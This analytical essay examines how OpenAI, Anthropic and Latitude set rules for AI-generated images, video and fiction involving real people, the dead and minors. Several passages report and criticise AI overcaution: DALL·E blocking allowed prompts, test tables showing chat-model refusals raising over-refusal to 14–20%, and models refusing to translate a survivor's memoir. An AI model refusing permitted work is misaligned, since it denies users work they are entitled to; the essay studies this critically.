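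The filters also blocked requests that the policy allowed. OpenAI admitted in the help article *I received a warning while using DALL·E 2. Will I be banned?* that it had built them to "err on the side of caution" and that they sometimes flagged innocent prompts. Mozilla Foundation's *Computer says no* describes a request for a picture of DALL·E 2's "feelings for environmental degradation". The system replied that the request might break the content policy but didn't explain how. None of the policy's eleven categories mentions the environment.

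DALL·E 3, released in 2023, kept the prompt filters and blocklists and added refusals by ChatGPT. OpenAI still tried to prevent any image of a public figure. GDELT Project's *Generative Image AI* found that when asked for certain American politicians, DALL·E drew generic stand-ins without refusing or giving a warning, and its versions of the Obamas were white. Like Grok's substitutions, this protected the person named. But a user who asks for Barack Obama and gets a white man with no explanation has reason to be annoyed, and a plain refusal would have been better.

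OpenAI has since abandoned much of the 2022 list, though some safety benchmarks still reuse it.

### Joanne Jang's case for fewer refusals

On 25 March 2025 OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI relaxed its rules even though the new system could alter uploaded photographs and produce photorealistic pictures, which made it better suited to deepfakes than DALL·E 2. Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, explained that week in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025) that OpenAI was moving away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" and towards preventing real-world harm.

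Jang argues that employees of an AI company should not decide what everyone else may create, partly because users keep finding good uses that the staff never imagined. She also thinks companies undervalue small pleasures. Her colleagues would ask whether people needed better memes if those memes could hurt someone. She came to see the question as unfair because it requires people to justify an ordinary joke against a hypothetical worst case. She also argues that refusals prevent some ideas and conversations from ever happening, and that nobody sees this loss.

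Permissive rules can also do harm that a company doesn't see. A woman may never find out that a stranger has altered her photograph, whereas a user whose request is refused knows about it and can complain. A company that relies on feedback after launch will therefore hear more from frustrated users than from people in her position. Jang's argument is strongest for requests that involve no real person, such as the inhaler diagram, where a refusal does some harm and protects hardly anybody.

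Jang's treatment of offence resembles Feinberg's distinction between offence and harm. Staff asked whether their discomfort with a request came from personal taste or from a risk of real-world harm. Earlier, the model had refused to make the person in a picture look heavier, or to make their eyes "look more Asian". These refusals were meant to avoid insulting people, but Jang points out that they implied there was something offensive about being heavy or Asian.

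But both examples involve editing a picture of a person. If the picture shows the user, Jang is clearly right. If it shows a classmate, the same request, word for word, may be a way to humiliate her, whether or not heaviness is offensive in itself. OpenAI concedes something similar in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), warning that users may find ways to bully people that only the target would recognise.

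The rule on hateful symbols changed in the same way. In 2022 OpenAI listed them among the things to avoid, but in 2025 it allowed a swastika in a critical, educational or neutral setting if the picture did not clearly praise extremism. It also generally allowed violence in art and fiction, while trying to prevent graphic, photorealistic violence in some contexts. It kept stronger restrictions for users who seemed to be under 18. Applying these rules takes more judgement than applying a list of subjects to avoid, because the same symbol can be acceptable in one picture and not in another.

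OpenAI became stricter in one respect, refusing requests for pictures in the style of a living artist. The complaint comes from the artist whose work the model has learned to imitate, even if the artist does not appear in the picture and its viewers are happy with it.

On public figures, Jang says OpenAI did not want to judge who was "important enough" to deserve protection. It therefore set up an opt-out list for "anyone who can be depicted by our models". Adult public figures could now appear in educational, historical, satirical and political pictures without their permission, subject to rules such as those on sexual content and violence. Willison's *Introducing 4o image generation* called this "much more permissive" than the policy for DALL·E.

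Even with the opt-out list, OpenAI still had to judge people's status, because its system card offers the opt-out to "public figures" and someone has to decide who counts as one. A model can draw the president from a name alone, but for most people it needs an uploaded photograph. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), last updated that July, told users not to edit an image of any real individual without their explicit consent. Users were therefore supposed to ask a private person first, but could depict a famous person who hadn't objected. That difference is defensible, since satire and news are mostly about famous people, but it isn't the equal treatment "regardless of their 'status'" that Jang described.

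### What the 2025 safeguards caught and what they wrongly refused

OpenAI tested two versions of the 4o safeguards. In one, classifiers checked the prompt, and more classifiers and a monitoring model checked the finished picture. In the other, the chat model could also refuse before any of this happened. OpenAI scored how often each version avoided unsafe output and how often it avoided over-refusal. Turned round into failure rates, the results were:

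| Test prompts | Unsafe output: filters only | Unsafe output: with chat refusals | Over-refusal: filters only | Over-refusal: with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations by outside testers trying to break the rules | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Synthetic conversations | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Prompts reflecting real-world use | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the outside testers' conversations, letting the chat model refuse requests lowered the rate of unsafe output by 1.6 percentage points and raised over-refusal by 8.5 points. Whether that was worthwhile depends on what the prevented images showed, since preventing a few sexual deepfakes could justify refusing many harmless cartoons, but preventing a few mildly gory paintings could not.

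Over-refusal rose most for violent, abusive or hateful imagery, where context matters most. On prompts from the human testers, chat refusals cut unsafe output in that group from 8.6% to 4.8% but raised over-refusal from 8.3% to 20.5%. For erotic content, over-refusal rose only from 8.8% to 11.6%. The chat model could presumably recognise a request for nudity more easily than it could tell a documentary picture of an atrocity from one celebrating it. Jang's more precise approach was therefore hardest to apply where she most wanted it.

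An automated grader scored these risk areas. OpenAI gave no scores for pictures of public figures or edits made without consent, and it grouped nonconsensual intimate imagery under erotic content. A reader can't tell from the results whether the system protected real women better or worse than invented ones, or whether it respected the opt-out list.

At launch, ChatGPT was not supposed to edit photorealistic images of children, and OpenAI published a test of the classifier that looked for them in uploads. On a set of nearly 4,000 images, the classifier caught 97% of the photorealistic children, but a fifth of the images it labelled as photorealistic children belonged in another category. It correctly identified only 77.6% of photorealistic adults, because OpenAI had tuned it to classify doubtful cases as children. Some young-looking adults therefore could not retouch their own portraits,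 a minor harm compared with the benefit of reducing the number of children whose pictures strangers can alter.

### Sora 2: permission from the living

Sora 2 made realistic video with sound, and its app had a public feed. OpenAI's policy for living people was opt-in. A user could record their face and voice as a "cameo", later renamed a "character", and choose who else could put it in a video. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) adds that the user could withdraw access at any time and see every video containing the character, including other users' unpublished drafts. The user could also turn on stricter settings that kept the character out of embarrassing situations.

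Access to drafts was unusual because a person depicted in a private fake normally never learns of it. Sora notified the person automatically, but only if the video used a character they had registered.

The policy failed to protect the actor Bryan Cranston, who had not opted in. Users made deepfakes of him without his consent or any payment, according to iphonewalle's *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025). On 20 October 2025 OpenAI published a joint statement with Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and talent agencies and their trade association about protecting voices and likenesses. The remedy for Cranston was better enforcement, since the existing policy already required his permission. His complaint was about payment as well as consent. An actor sells the use of his face, so an unpaid performance costs him money even if it flatters him.

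By March 2026 OpenAI also let users upload photographs of friends and relatives and turn them into video, provided they declared that the people shown had agreed. OpenAI restricted these videos more tightly than characters, and more tightly still if the photograph included a child or a young-looking person. But the declaration comes from the person who wants the video, so the pupils in Almendralejo could have made one, and the friend in the photograph might never hear about it.

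### Martin Luther King Jr. and the other dead

Sora 2 did not require a cameo to depict historical figures. WYSU (2025) reported that within three weeks of the launch, fake videos of Martin Luther King Jr. making crude or racist remarks, robbing a grocery store and speeding away from the police had spread across social media. His daughter Bernice King objected to what Fortune (2025) quotes as the "demeaning, disjointed" use of his image. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr.* describes another video in which he wrestled Malcolm X. Malcolm X's daughter, Ilyasah Shabazz, asked why developers did not show the care they would want for their own families.

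On 16 October 2025, OpenAI and Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate announced that Sora would stop depicting him while the company strengthened its safeguards for historical figures. OpenAI said there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting such people but that public figures and their families "should ultimately have control" over their likenesses. Representatives of other dead people could now ask for the same treatment, so the rule for the dead had become opt-out, with the choice left to their estates. *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma*, a post for a University of North Carolina law journal, points out that Sora could still depict other dead people.

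It isn't obvious whom such a rule protects. A video made in 2025 cannot embarrass King, and a tradition going back to Epicurus holds that nothing can harm a person who no longer exists. Feinberg disagreed in *Harm to Others* (1984), where he argued that some interests outlast their owner, including the interest in a good name, and that the victim of a posthumous harm is the person as he was when alive. On this view, King, who gave his life to civil rights, had an interest in not becoming a mouthpiece for racist jokes, and the videos set that interest back. Critics reply that the videos made nothing in King's life worse. Feinberg can answer that people reasonably care about what happens after they die, as anyone who writes a will does, and that they care about the world, not only about their own experiences.

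De Ruiter's question, whether the person would object to the portrayal, can also be applied to some of the dead. King left a large record of what he believed, so it is fairly clear that he would have objected to the grocery-store video. It is much less certain whether he would have objected to a respectful reconstruction of a speech that nobody filmed. For someone who left no such record, such as a medieval peasant, the question would be practically impossible to answer.

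The families are alive, so their claim does not depend on any theory of posthumous harm. Zelda Williams, daughter of the comedian Robin Williams, asked people on Instagram to stop sending her AI videos of him, according to People of Color in Tech (2025). Feinberg's point about the book on the shelf doesn't apply to her, because she was an unwilling audience for videos that people sent her directly. A label wouldn't help her either, since she already knows the videos are fake. But her complaint is strongest against the people who send them, and it gives less reason to stop a teacher from making a video of a dead president for a class.

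Family control has its own problems. Relatives may disagree with each other, license a use that the dead person would have hated, or prefer a flattering version of history. *Selma*, a 2014 film about King, used newly written speeches because another studio held the rights to the real ones. That restriction came from copyright, not likeness, but it shows that an estate's property rights can limit how later generations portray a public figure. OpenAI mentioned the free-speech interest but gave families the final word, without saying when, if ever, free speech would outweigh a family's wishes.

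A video might harm the public even if the family permits it. A convincing fake of King endorsing a present-day politician would leave viewers with a false belief about history. A clear label would help with that, but not much with the grocery-store video, which probably fooled few people and relied on a racial stereotype that can hurt living Black people even if everyone knows the scene is synthetic. The Oversight Board similarly treated the antisemitic image of a Jewish man with the devil as hateful whatever its origin.

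OpenAI's response to the King videos mainly addressed the family's concerns. That settled the dispute, but if a video shows a historical figure with no known descendants acting out a stereotype, no estate will ask OpenAI to block it, and only the company's general rules on hateful content apply. For such videos, a rule about the message would work better than one about the likeness. A rule about likeness makes more sense for someone who died recently, because more people who knew them are still alive.

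### Who carries the burden of saying no

Between 2022 and 2026 OpenAI tried most of the possible defaults:

| Rule | Who had to act | A person who never heard of the tool |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 blocks public figures and uploads of realistic faces | Nobody | Protected, if the filter works |
| ChatGPT in 2025 draws public figures unless they opt out | The public figure | Can be depicted |
| ChatGPT in 2025 requires consent for edits of real people | The user | Depends on the user's honesty |
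| Sora uses a living person's character only if they opt in | The person depicted, to give permission | Protected, if the filter works |
| Sora accepts photographs after a declaration of consent | The user | Depends on the user's honesty |
| Sora depicts the dead unless an estate opts out | The estate | Can be depicted, if no relative hears of it |

The default matters because few people will ever change it. About two weeks after the 4o launch, UTS (2025) noted a flood of generated images of public figures, and that Australian politicians had apparently either decided against opting out or not known that they could. Politicians have staff to look after their image, but a minor television presenter or a retired athlete is less likely to find the form, and each new company may add another. A company also has to recognise a person to enforce their opt-out, and may need pictures that the person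 would rather not hand over.

According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*, OpenAI told policymakers that opt-outs from AI training raise "significant implementation challenges", yet Sora 2 offered an opt-out to the owners of copyrighted characters. The two positions can be partly reconciled, because finding every copy of a work in a huge dataset is harder than blocking a character's name when somebody types it. But the practical objection is then about who has to do the work, and an opt-out leaves it to the rights holder.

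An opt-in avoids all this by treating silence as refusal, but it also restricts satire. Hardly any unflattering cartoon of a politician will be possible if the politician has to permit it, and the politicians most in need of mockery are unlikely to register a cameo. An opt-out only partly fixes that, because thin-skinned politicians can still opt out, leaving only the more tolerant ones open to satire. Neither default depends on what the picture shows. For public figures, it would be better to allow obvious satire even if they object and to refuse realistic compromising scenes even if they have never objected.

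The public gains very little from realistic videos of private people, however, so requiring their permission prevents little of value and protects everyone who has never heard of the product. The difficulty is proving that they gave permission. Sora's characters came fairly close to solving this, since the person had to record themselves. For convenience, OpenAI later allowed photograph uploads, which lost most of that advantage.

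### OpenAI's rules and products in late 2026

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora, one day after publishing its account of the app's safeguards. AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) says the app had alarmed Hollywood and others, but OpenAI cited money and computing power as its reasons, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The app and website closed on 26 April, and *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* says developers' access ends on 24 September. OpenAI also said it would not support video generation in ChatGPT, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). DALL·E 2 and 3 were due to shut down on 12 May (Chatly's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0* (2026)).

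Of OpenAI's image and video tools, only image generation remains, in ChatGPT and for developers. OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.5 in September, and its *Deployment safety* page already lists a system card for version 2.6. The July 2025 guidance on images and video is not in *Terms & policies*, OpenAI's current list of rules, so the general documents matter more.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". A picture breaks this rule only if the person depicted has not consented and the audience could be confused about whether it is authentic. An obvious cartoon of the mayor with the envelope is allowed without her consent, because nobody could mistake it for a photograph. A photorealistic version is not, though the policy leaves open whether a label would prevent enough confusion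 to make it acceptable. If the mayor consents to a realistic fake, this rule does not apply, but separate bans on deceit and political campaigning might.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated a week earlier, are stricter. They prohibit using "Visual Capabilities" to reproduce anyone's likeness without express consent, and don't mention confusion. "Visual Capabilities" means the models' ability to accept images and videos as input, so the rule may cover only uploads. On that reading, a user could request a caricature of the mayor by describing her in words, but not by uploading her portrait. That would continue the 2025 distinction between public figures whom the model can depict from a name and people whose photographs a user has to supply. The distinction is sensible, but few users would work it out from the text. The terms still mention the Sora feed and cameos, which disappeared months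 earlier.

OpenAI requires developers who use its Prompt-to-Voice feature to have express consent before reproducing anyone's voice, which protects the speaker. They must also disclose that any generated speech comes from AI, which protects the listener.

Google gives deception a larger role. The December 2024 version of its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy bans impersonating a living or dead person without explicit disclosure and in order to deceive. That clause permits a clearly labelled video of King even if his family objects, though Google's rules on hate or harassment might still exclude some of the videos on Sora. Consent matters elsewhere in the policy, for instance in its ban on nonconsensual intimate imagery. Google also allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, which OpenAI's usage policies do not spell out for likenesses.

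OpenAI has changed its tests along with its rules. Its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, describes a move from matching pictures against a list of categories to judging whether an output would do real harm. In standard mode, the model produced violating images in 22.0% of attempts with prompts written to break the rules, and the filters caught all but 27 of those 685 images. In "thinking" mode, where the model reasons before it draws, the share was 6.7%, because OpenAI had trained it to turn a bad request into an acceptable picture. After filtering, 99.1% of attempts in standard mode and 99.2% in thinking mode were safe.

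The September tests of Images 2.5 suggest how far OpenAI has relaxed its rules on political content, which it barred in 2022. On the main model, 90.4% of prompts designed to break the political rules produced a picture that OpenAI judged safe. For sexual content the figure was 10.4%, and the system blocked nearly all the other prompts. OpenAI does not say whether the political pictures still showed the politician the user had named or somebody else, as with DALL-E's white Obamas. Neither the April card nor the September one gives an over-refusal rate, so it is unclear whether teachers and cartoonists now get the pictures that the old rules denied them.

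## Fiction, minors and adult readers: the written rules for text models

Most of the disputes over OpenAI's image tools involved a real person's face or a public audience. A story from a chatbot may have neither, because its characters can be invented and its only reader may be the person who asked for it. A company that bars its chatbot from writing such a story has to object to the text itself or to its effect on that reader.

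American law is more lenient towards written depictions of child sexual abuse than towards pictures. In *Ferber*, the Supreme Court limited the category of child pornography to works that show children visually, since nobody has to abuse a child to write a scene. Text can still be obscene, as the Court held in *Kaplan v. California* (1973). In 2008 Karen Fletcher, who ran a website of stories about the sexual abuse of children, pleaded guilty to federal obscenity charges. But prosecutions over text alone are rare, so the developer's own rules matter most for a chatbot's fiction.

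### Three tiers in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in its public Model Spec. In February 2025 it placed the document in the public domain and released prompts for testing it. The latest version dates from 29 October 2026 and, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reorganises the guidance around five values, including harm minimisation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the previous version and found the two similar in philosophy and practice. The "red lines" have not changed, including the one against using OpenAI's models to create CSAM.

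The version that OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier sorts problematic content into three tiers:

- **Prohibited:** The model should never produce this content, even by transforming text that the user supplies. The only entry is sexual content involving minors, "whether fictional or real".
- **Restricted:** This tier includes detailed instructions for dangerous or illicit activities, and sensitive personal data. The model should not supply such content, even for historical or informational purposes, but it may transform what the user has provided.
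- **Sensitive:** This tier includes erotica and extreme gore. The model may produce them in suitable contexts, such as medicine, news or art, and may transform supplied text.

The prohibited tier has an exception that lets a model discuss the sexual abuse of minors when the setting is educational or a person is describing harm done to them, as long as the discussion is factual and non-graphic. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a story about a school pupil having sex with a teacher. The model declines but offers a story, without sexual detail, about the psychological, ethical and legal consequences.

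The scope of the artistic exception for erotica is less clear. In another example, a user asks for a "steamy story" about two people on a train, and the model writes one that stops short of explicit detail. A story is presumably art, so OpenAI must require more than that before it allows explicit writing, but the example doesn't show how much more.

### One novel, three translation requests

Suppose someone pastes in pages from a Spanish novel and asks for an English translation. On one page a chemist recites a working recipe for methamphetamine. Another has an explicit scene between two adults, and a third has a sexual scene with a fifteen-year-old character. Under the October 2025 rules, the requests would turn out roughly like this:

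| Page | If the user asks the model to write it from scratch | If the user asks for a translation |
|---|---|---|
| Drug recipe | A general overview without the recipe | Translate, without filling gaps or correcting the method |
| Explicit scene between adults | Usually a non-explicit version | Translate |
| Sexual scene with a fifteen-year-old | Refuse | Refuse |

OpenAI explains that a user who already has a text gains very little from a transformed copy, so the added risk is minimal. Many other tools can also translate or correct a text. Both points also apply to the third page, which the user already has and could translate with another tool. If the harm lay only in what the reader gains, the model should translate all three pages.

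Pointing to new readers doesn't help either. An English version of the third page would reach people who can't read Spanish, but so would an English version of the recipe, which could lead to real injuries. OpenAI could reply that sexual abuse of children is so serious that even a tiny added risk is too much. That is a plausible reason for caution, but anyone who gives it still has to explain how translating a page about a fictional child endangers a real one.

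For the answers to differ as they do, OpenAI must think the text itself is harmful, or that producing it is wrong even if no reader gains anything. The Model Spec also lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among its goals, which suggests a more self-interested explanation. Newspapers would probably not distinguish between a chatbot that composed a sexual scene about a child and one that only translated it.

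In the restricted tier, OpenAI treats real people very differently from fictional minors. In its example, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. The model should comply, on the assumption that the user has the right to use the file. A rule meant to protect real people can therefore give way to an assumption about the user, which leaves a graduate who doesn't want to be in the spreadsheet with less protection than an invented fifteen-year-old gets from the rule on fictional minors. This is defensible, because most people with such a directory have an ordinary use for it and already have the numbers. The October 2026 version may narrow the gap a little, since Mowshowitz reports that it puts more emphasis on the exposure of private information when it explains the purpose of its highest-level rules.

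### The same text for a younger reader

The Model Spec gives its rules different levels of authority. The ban on sexual content involving minors is a "root" rule, which nobody can override in a conversation, not even OpenAI through its standing instructions to a model. The limit on erotica is a "system" rule, which OpenAI can change for a particular product or kind of user, for example by age. What a model may write can therefore depend on the reader when a scene involves only adults, but not when sexual content involves a minor.

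In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users under 18. It promised to put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, to encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help, to treat teenagers as neither small children nor adults, and to be clear about what they can expect. ContentGrip's *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens* reports that the rules bar first-person romantic or sexual roleplay with teenagers, even in a fictional, historical or educational setting.

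That rule also makes no exception for fiction, but for a different reason. A sixteen-year-old may read *Romeo and Juliet* at school, but its lovers speak to each other. A chatbot in a first-person romance speaks to her as her boyfriend, and can do so for months. Whether the lover speaks to another character or to the reader would hardly matter if the harm were in the words. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a further update in August 2026 that clarified which kinds of relational interaction with teenagers are appropriate.

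OpenAI's wider child-safety policy covers both children in the content and children who use the service. Its banned uses include CSAM, "whether or not any portion is AI generated", exposing minors to graphic sexual or violent content, and "underaged sexual or violent roleplay", which could mean roleplay by a minor or about one. OpenAI presumably wants to stop both, but it would have to detect them differently. It can find an underage character by reading the story, but that may not identify an underage user, who may write exactly what an adult would.

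OpenAI therefore estimates users' ages. According to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (18 August 2026), people are automatically placed in a separate teen version if they say they are between 13 and 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. Adults the system misjudges get answers meant for teenagers, and teenagers it misses get the adult version. The adult version also withholds most erotica, but if OpenAI relaxed that limit, the second error would do much more damage.

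The title *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide* (Ortutay, 2026) makes the teen version sound like a ban on subjects, much like DALL·E 2's old list. A literal ban would fail a teenager asking about contraception, whom the Model Spec's exception for sex education is meant to help. In October, after extensive testing, the child-safety group Common Sense Media called the product an unacceptable risk and reported failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

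### The adult mode OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to relax the limit for adults. Its October 2025 Model Spec notes that many users and developers wanted a "grown-up mode" and that the company was exploring ways to allow erotica and gore in age-appropriate contexts, while keeping sexual deepfakes off limits. That month its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that verified adults would be able to get erotica from ChatGPT. When people objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). His reply is close to Feinberg's view of the book on the shelf.

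OpenAI delayed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that the company wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. In September the plan still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content (Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026)).

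OpenAI's stated reason is harm to the user. An age check can keep minors out, but it doesn't protect adults who become too attached to a chatbot. Protecting them is paternalistic, though a company may reasonably want evidence before it offers a product that could exploit lonely people. Still, the worry seems to call for limits on long, intimate conversations more than on explicit words. It has little to do with a novelist who wants to write one sex scene, yet she is still waiting for the same feature. Other companies have made different choices. According to Jess Asato's lawyers, xAI told Grok that adult sexual content was unrestricted.

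### *Paxton*: an age check for lawful material

American states can now require some sexual websites to check ages. A 2023 Texas law, H.B. 1181, applies to commercial sites on which more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. The definition adapts the *Miller* test to younger readers, so it covers much that adults have a constitutional right to see. Sites must verify each visitor's age through digital or government identification, or through a commercially reasonable method that uses transaction records. Sites that don't comply face penalties of up to $10,000 a day, and up to $250,000 more if a minor accesses the material.

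The trade association that had won the 2002 case on virtual images challenged the law in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, and lost in the Supreme Court by six votes to three on 27 June 2025. The Court had held in *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968) that a state may stop shops from selling minors sexual material that is lawful for adults. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned in *Paxton* that the power to keep such material from minors includes the power to ask for proof of age. He wrote that adults have no First Amendment right to avoid age verification, and that the burden on them is therefore only incidental.

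Because of that conclusion, the Court applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent for strict scrutiny, because Texas had burdened adults' access to protected speech based on its content. She said the law might pass even that test if Texas could show that it had no less restrictive way to protect children.

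Adults have a serious complaint about privacy, because a website may connect a name to a record of sexual tastes, whereas a shop assistant glances at a driving licence and forgets it. Texas forbids sites and their verification companies to keep the identifying information, but visitors cannot easily confirm that they have deleted it. The majority thought this kind of burden was a normal part of checking age.

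*Paxton* is about as purely audience-based as any ruling, because the same page is lawful for a thirty-year-old but not for a fifteen-year-old. It doesn't let a state ban the material for everyone, so it leaves the 2002 ruling and *Anderegg* in place.

ChatGPT is very unlikely to reach the Texas threshold, because far less than a third of its output is sexual. A service that sells only erotic roleplay might, but the statute defines much of the covered material in terms of displays and depictions, and a court would have to decide how that applies to prose. Estimating age from a person's behaviour probably would not satisfy the law. If OpenAI opened a separate site for erotica, it might have to ask Texans for proof of age that it does not ask for on ChatGPT.

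### What Anthropic makes absolute

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic mostly relies on the model's judgement, but it lists seven "hard constraints" that no instruction or argument can override. Most concern catastrophes, such as weapons capable of mass casualties and attempts to seize extraordinary power. The last is that Claude should never generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

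Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules with the Claude constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October 2026 Model Spec widened the difference. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company does not train models to decide which instructions to obey based on their own view of the social good. But Anthropic also uses a rule for sexual material about children. Its constitution tells Claude to hold firm even against an argument it finds interesting and cannot immediately answer.

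The hard constraints apply only in flagrant cases, where Claude knows, or thinks it quite likely, that it would be doing the forbidden thing. Claude is supposed to use its ordinary judgement in less clear cases. A scene whose characters have no stated age could therefore fall outside the constraints, but Claude might still refuse it after weighing the context.

The version of Anthropic's usage policy that took effect in September 2025 bans sexualising minors "including in fictional settings or via roleplay", so it covers invented children. It treats everyone under 18 as a minor, whatever the local law. The constitution forbids Claude to "generate" CSAM, which leaves open whether translating it counts as generating it, a question OpenAI answers expressly.

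The usage policy also bans sexually explicit content about adults, including depictions of sex acts and erotic chats. No hard constraint requires this ban, so Anthropic could relax it without changing its absolute limits. The constitution leaves more to Claude's judgement for other difficult fiction. If a novelist wants a realistic portrayal of a crime, Claude should weigh the value of the creative work against the chance that someone could use the details to do harm. Claude may therefore treat a request for a burglar's state of mind differently from a request for the exact method for defeating a lock.

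Real people also come under judgement and ordinary policy instead of the hard constraints. In the standing instructions it published for its Claude 4 models in 2025, Anthropic told them to write happily about fictional characters but to avoid creative writing about real, named public figures and persuasive writing that attributed invented quotations to them. This protects reputations but makes satire harder, because satire has to name its target or at least make it obvious.

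### AI Dungeon's filter and its second reader

Latitude, the company behind the game AI Dungeon, had to enforce a rule on fictional minors before most of these documents existed. Players typed what their character did, and a language model continued the story. By 2021 the game ran partly on OpenAI's GPT-3. That May, Tom Simonite reported in *Wired* that a monitoring system had found some players using the game to generate sexual stories involving children, and that OpenAI had asked Latitude to act immediately.

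In late April Latitude introduced an automatic filter. Players soon complained that it was blocking innocent stories, including one that mentioned an "8-year-old laptop". The rule didn't cover that phrase, but the filter had evidently taken the age as a sign of a child. Today's models are much better at distinguishing an object's age from a child's, but they still have to interpret stories in which a character's age is missing, contradictory or implausible.

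Players complained more angrily about privacy. Latitude said that its staff might read stories the filter had flagged, even unpublished ones. Many players had expected that nobody else would see the erotic adventures they wrote about adults, but staff could now read one if the filter flagged it by mistake. A security researcher also found a flaw that exposed players' stories. An analysis of about 188,000 adventures from April suggested that nearly a third contained sexually explicit material, so a leak or a mistaken flag could embarrass many players who had done nothing wrong.

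Human review lets someone besides the player read a private story, and players who had broken no rule had good reason to mind. A filter that only blocks a continuation need not involve another reader. That August, Latitude announced that it would stop using human review to moderate unpublished single-player stories and would instead use technical barriers to keep the model from producing sexual content about children. Such content was still prohibited, but the company no longer needed to read players' drafts to enforce the rule.

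A company that blocks content without reviewing it may also miss someone who is planning to hurt a real child. OpenAI now does more than refuse requests. On 16 November 2026 it announced interventions that "interrupt harmful behavior and point people toward help", along with a tool for detecting CSAM and support for investigators (OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*). Those interventions treat the user as someone who might do harm or might want to stop, which a text filter can't do.

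### Should the rule on fictional minors have exceptions?

An absolute rule, one that no purpose overrides, can still cover fairly little. OpenAI's rule allows non-graphic discussion, and Anthropic's hard constraint leaves doubtful cases to judgement. The dispute is over whether an explicit scene should ever be acceptable because of who wants it or why.

A chatbot has almost no way to check who a user is or why they are asking. A novelist, a survivor and a person with a sexual interest in children can all type that they are writing a novel. OpenAI makes this point about a different rule, in a Model Spec example where a man asks for political arguments tailored to himself. If the model complied, anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. The Model Spec also tells the model not to question users about an unclear purpose to decide whether to refuse.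 Anyone could therefore use an exception for serious fiction by claiming to be writing it.

Defenders also say that calling a text fiction changes very little about it, so someone who wants the material for sexual gratification gets the same scene whether or not it is part of a novel. This argument doesn't depend on the claims about grooming and normalisation that failed in *Anderegg*, because it shows only that an exception for fiction would not separate good uses from bad ones.

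An absolute rule also means the model doesn't have to reconsider the justification for each request. A user can try any number of justifications and needs only one to succeed, so a model that judges every case on its merits will eventually accept a bad one. But the rule removes only the question of intent, and the model still has to decide whether a character is a minor and whether the scene is sexual, which caused problems for AI Dungeon's players. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the October 2026 Model Spec have overdetermined answers and teach the model little about difficult cases. The earlier example of the pupil and the teacher has the same fault. An example with a forty-year-old narrator recalling her first relationship at seventeen would have been more useful.

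The simplest objection, that the story has no victim, is a strong argument against punishing someone for words that are not obscene, but a much weaker one for making a company write them. OpenAI and Anthropic can refuse, as a human ghostwriter could, without proving that publishing the story would injure someone.

Writers have a better objection, which is that rules against sexual content involving minors could also block serious fiction about abuse. In Canada, where the definition of child pornography can include written material, prosecutors charged the Quebec novelist Yvan Godbout over a passage about the abuse of a child in his 2017 horror novel, *Hansel et Gretel*. A judge acquitted him in 2020 and struck down parts of the definition because they violated freedom of expression. Toni Morrison's *The Bluest Eye* includes a father's rape of his daughter, told largely from his point of view,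 and few readers would think the novel better without it. A model that followed OpenAI's rule could discuss that scene but might well refuse to help an author draft one like it.

The usual reply is that the author can write the scene herself and use the model for everything else. That seems fair for original composition, since a novelist goes without help on only a few pages, and the alternative is a system that writes explicit scenes about children for anyone who mentions a novel. The reply works less well as AI becomes part of ordinary word processors, because the software may then not correct even the punctuation on those pages.

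Survivors have the strongest case against the rule. OpenAI lets the model discuss a survivor's account in non-graphic terms, which is enough for most conversations. But the model can't correct the grammar in a woman's explicit memoir of her childhood, or translate a refugee's detailed statement about abuse for a court. Neither person is asking it to invent anything. A refusal may also suggest to them that what happened is too shameful to put into words.

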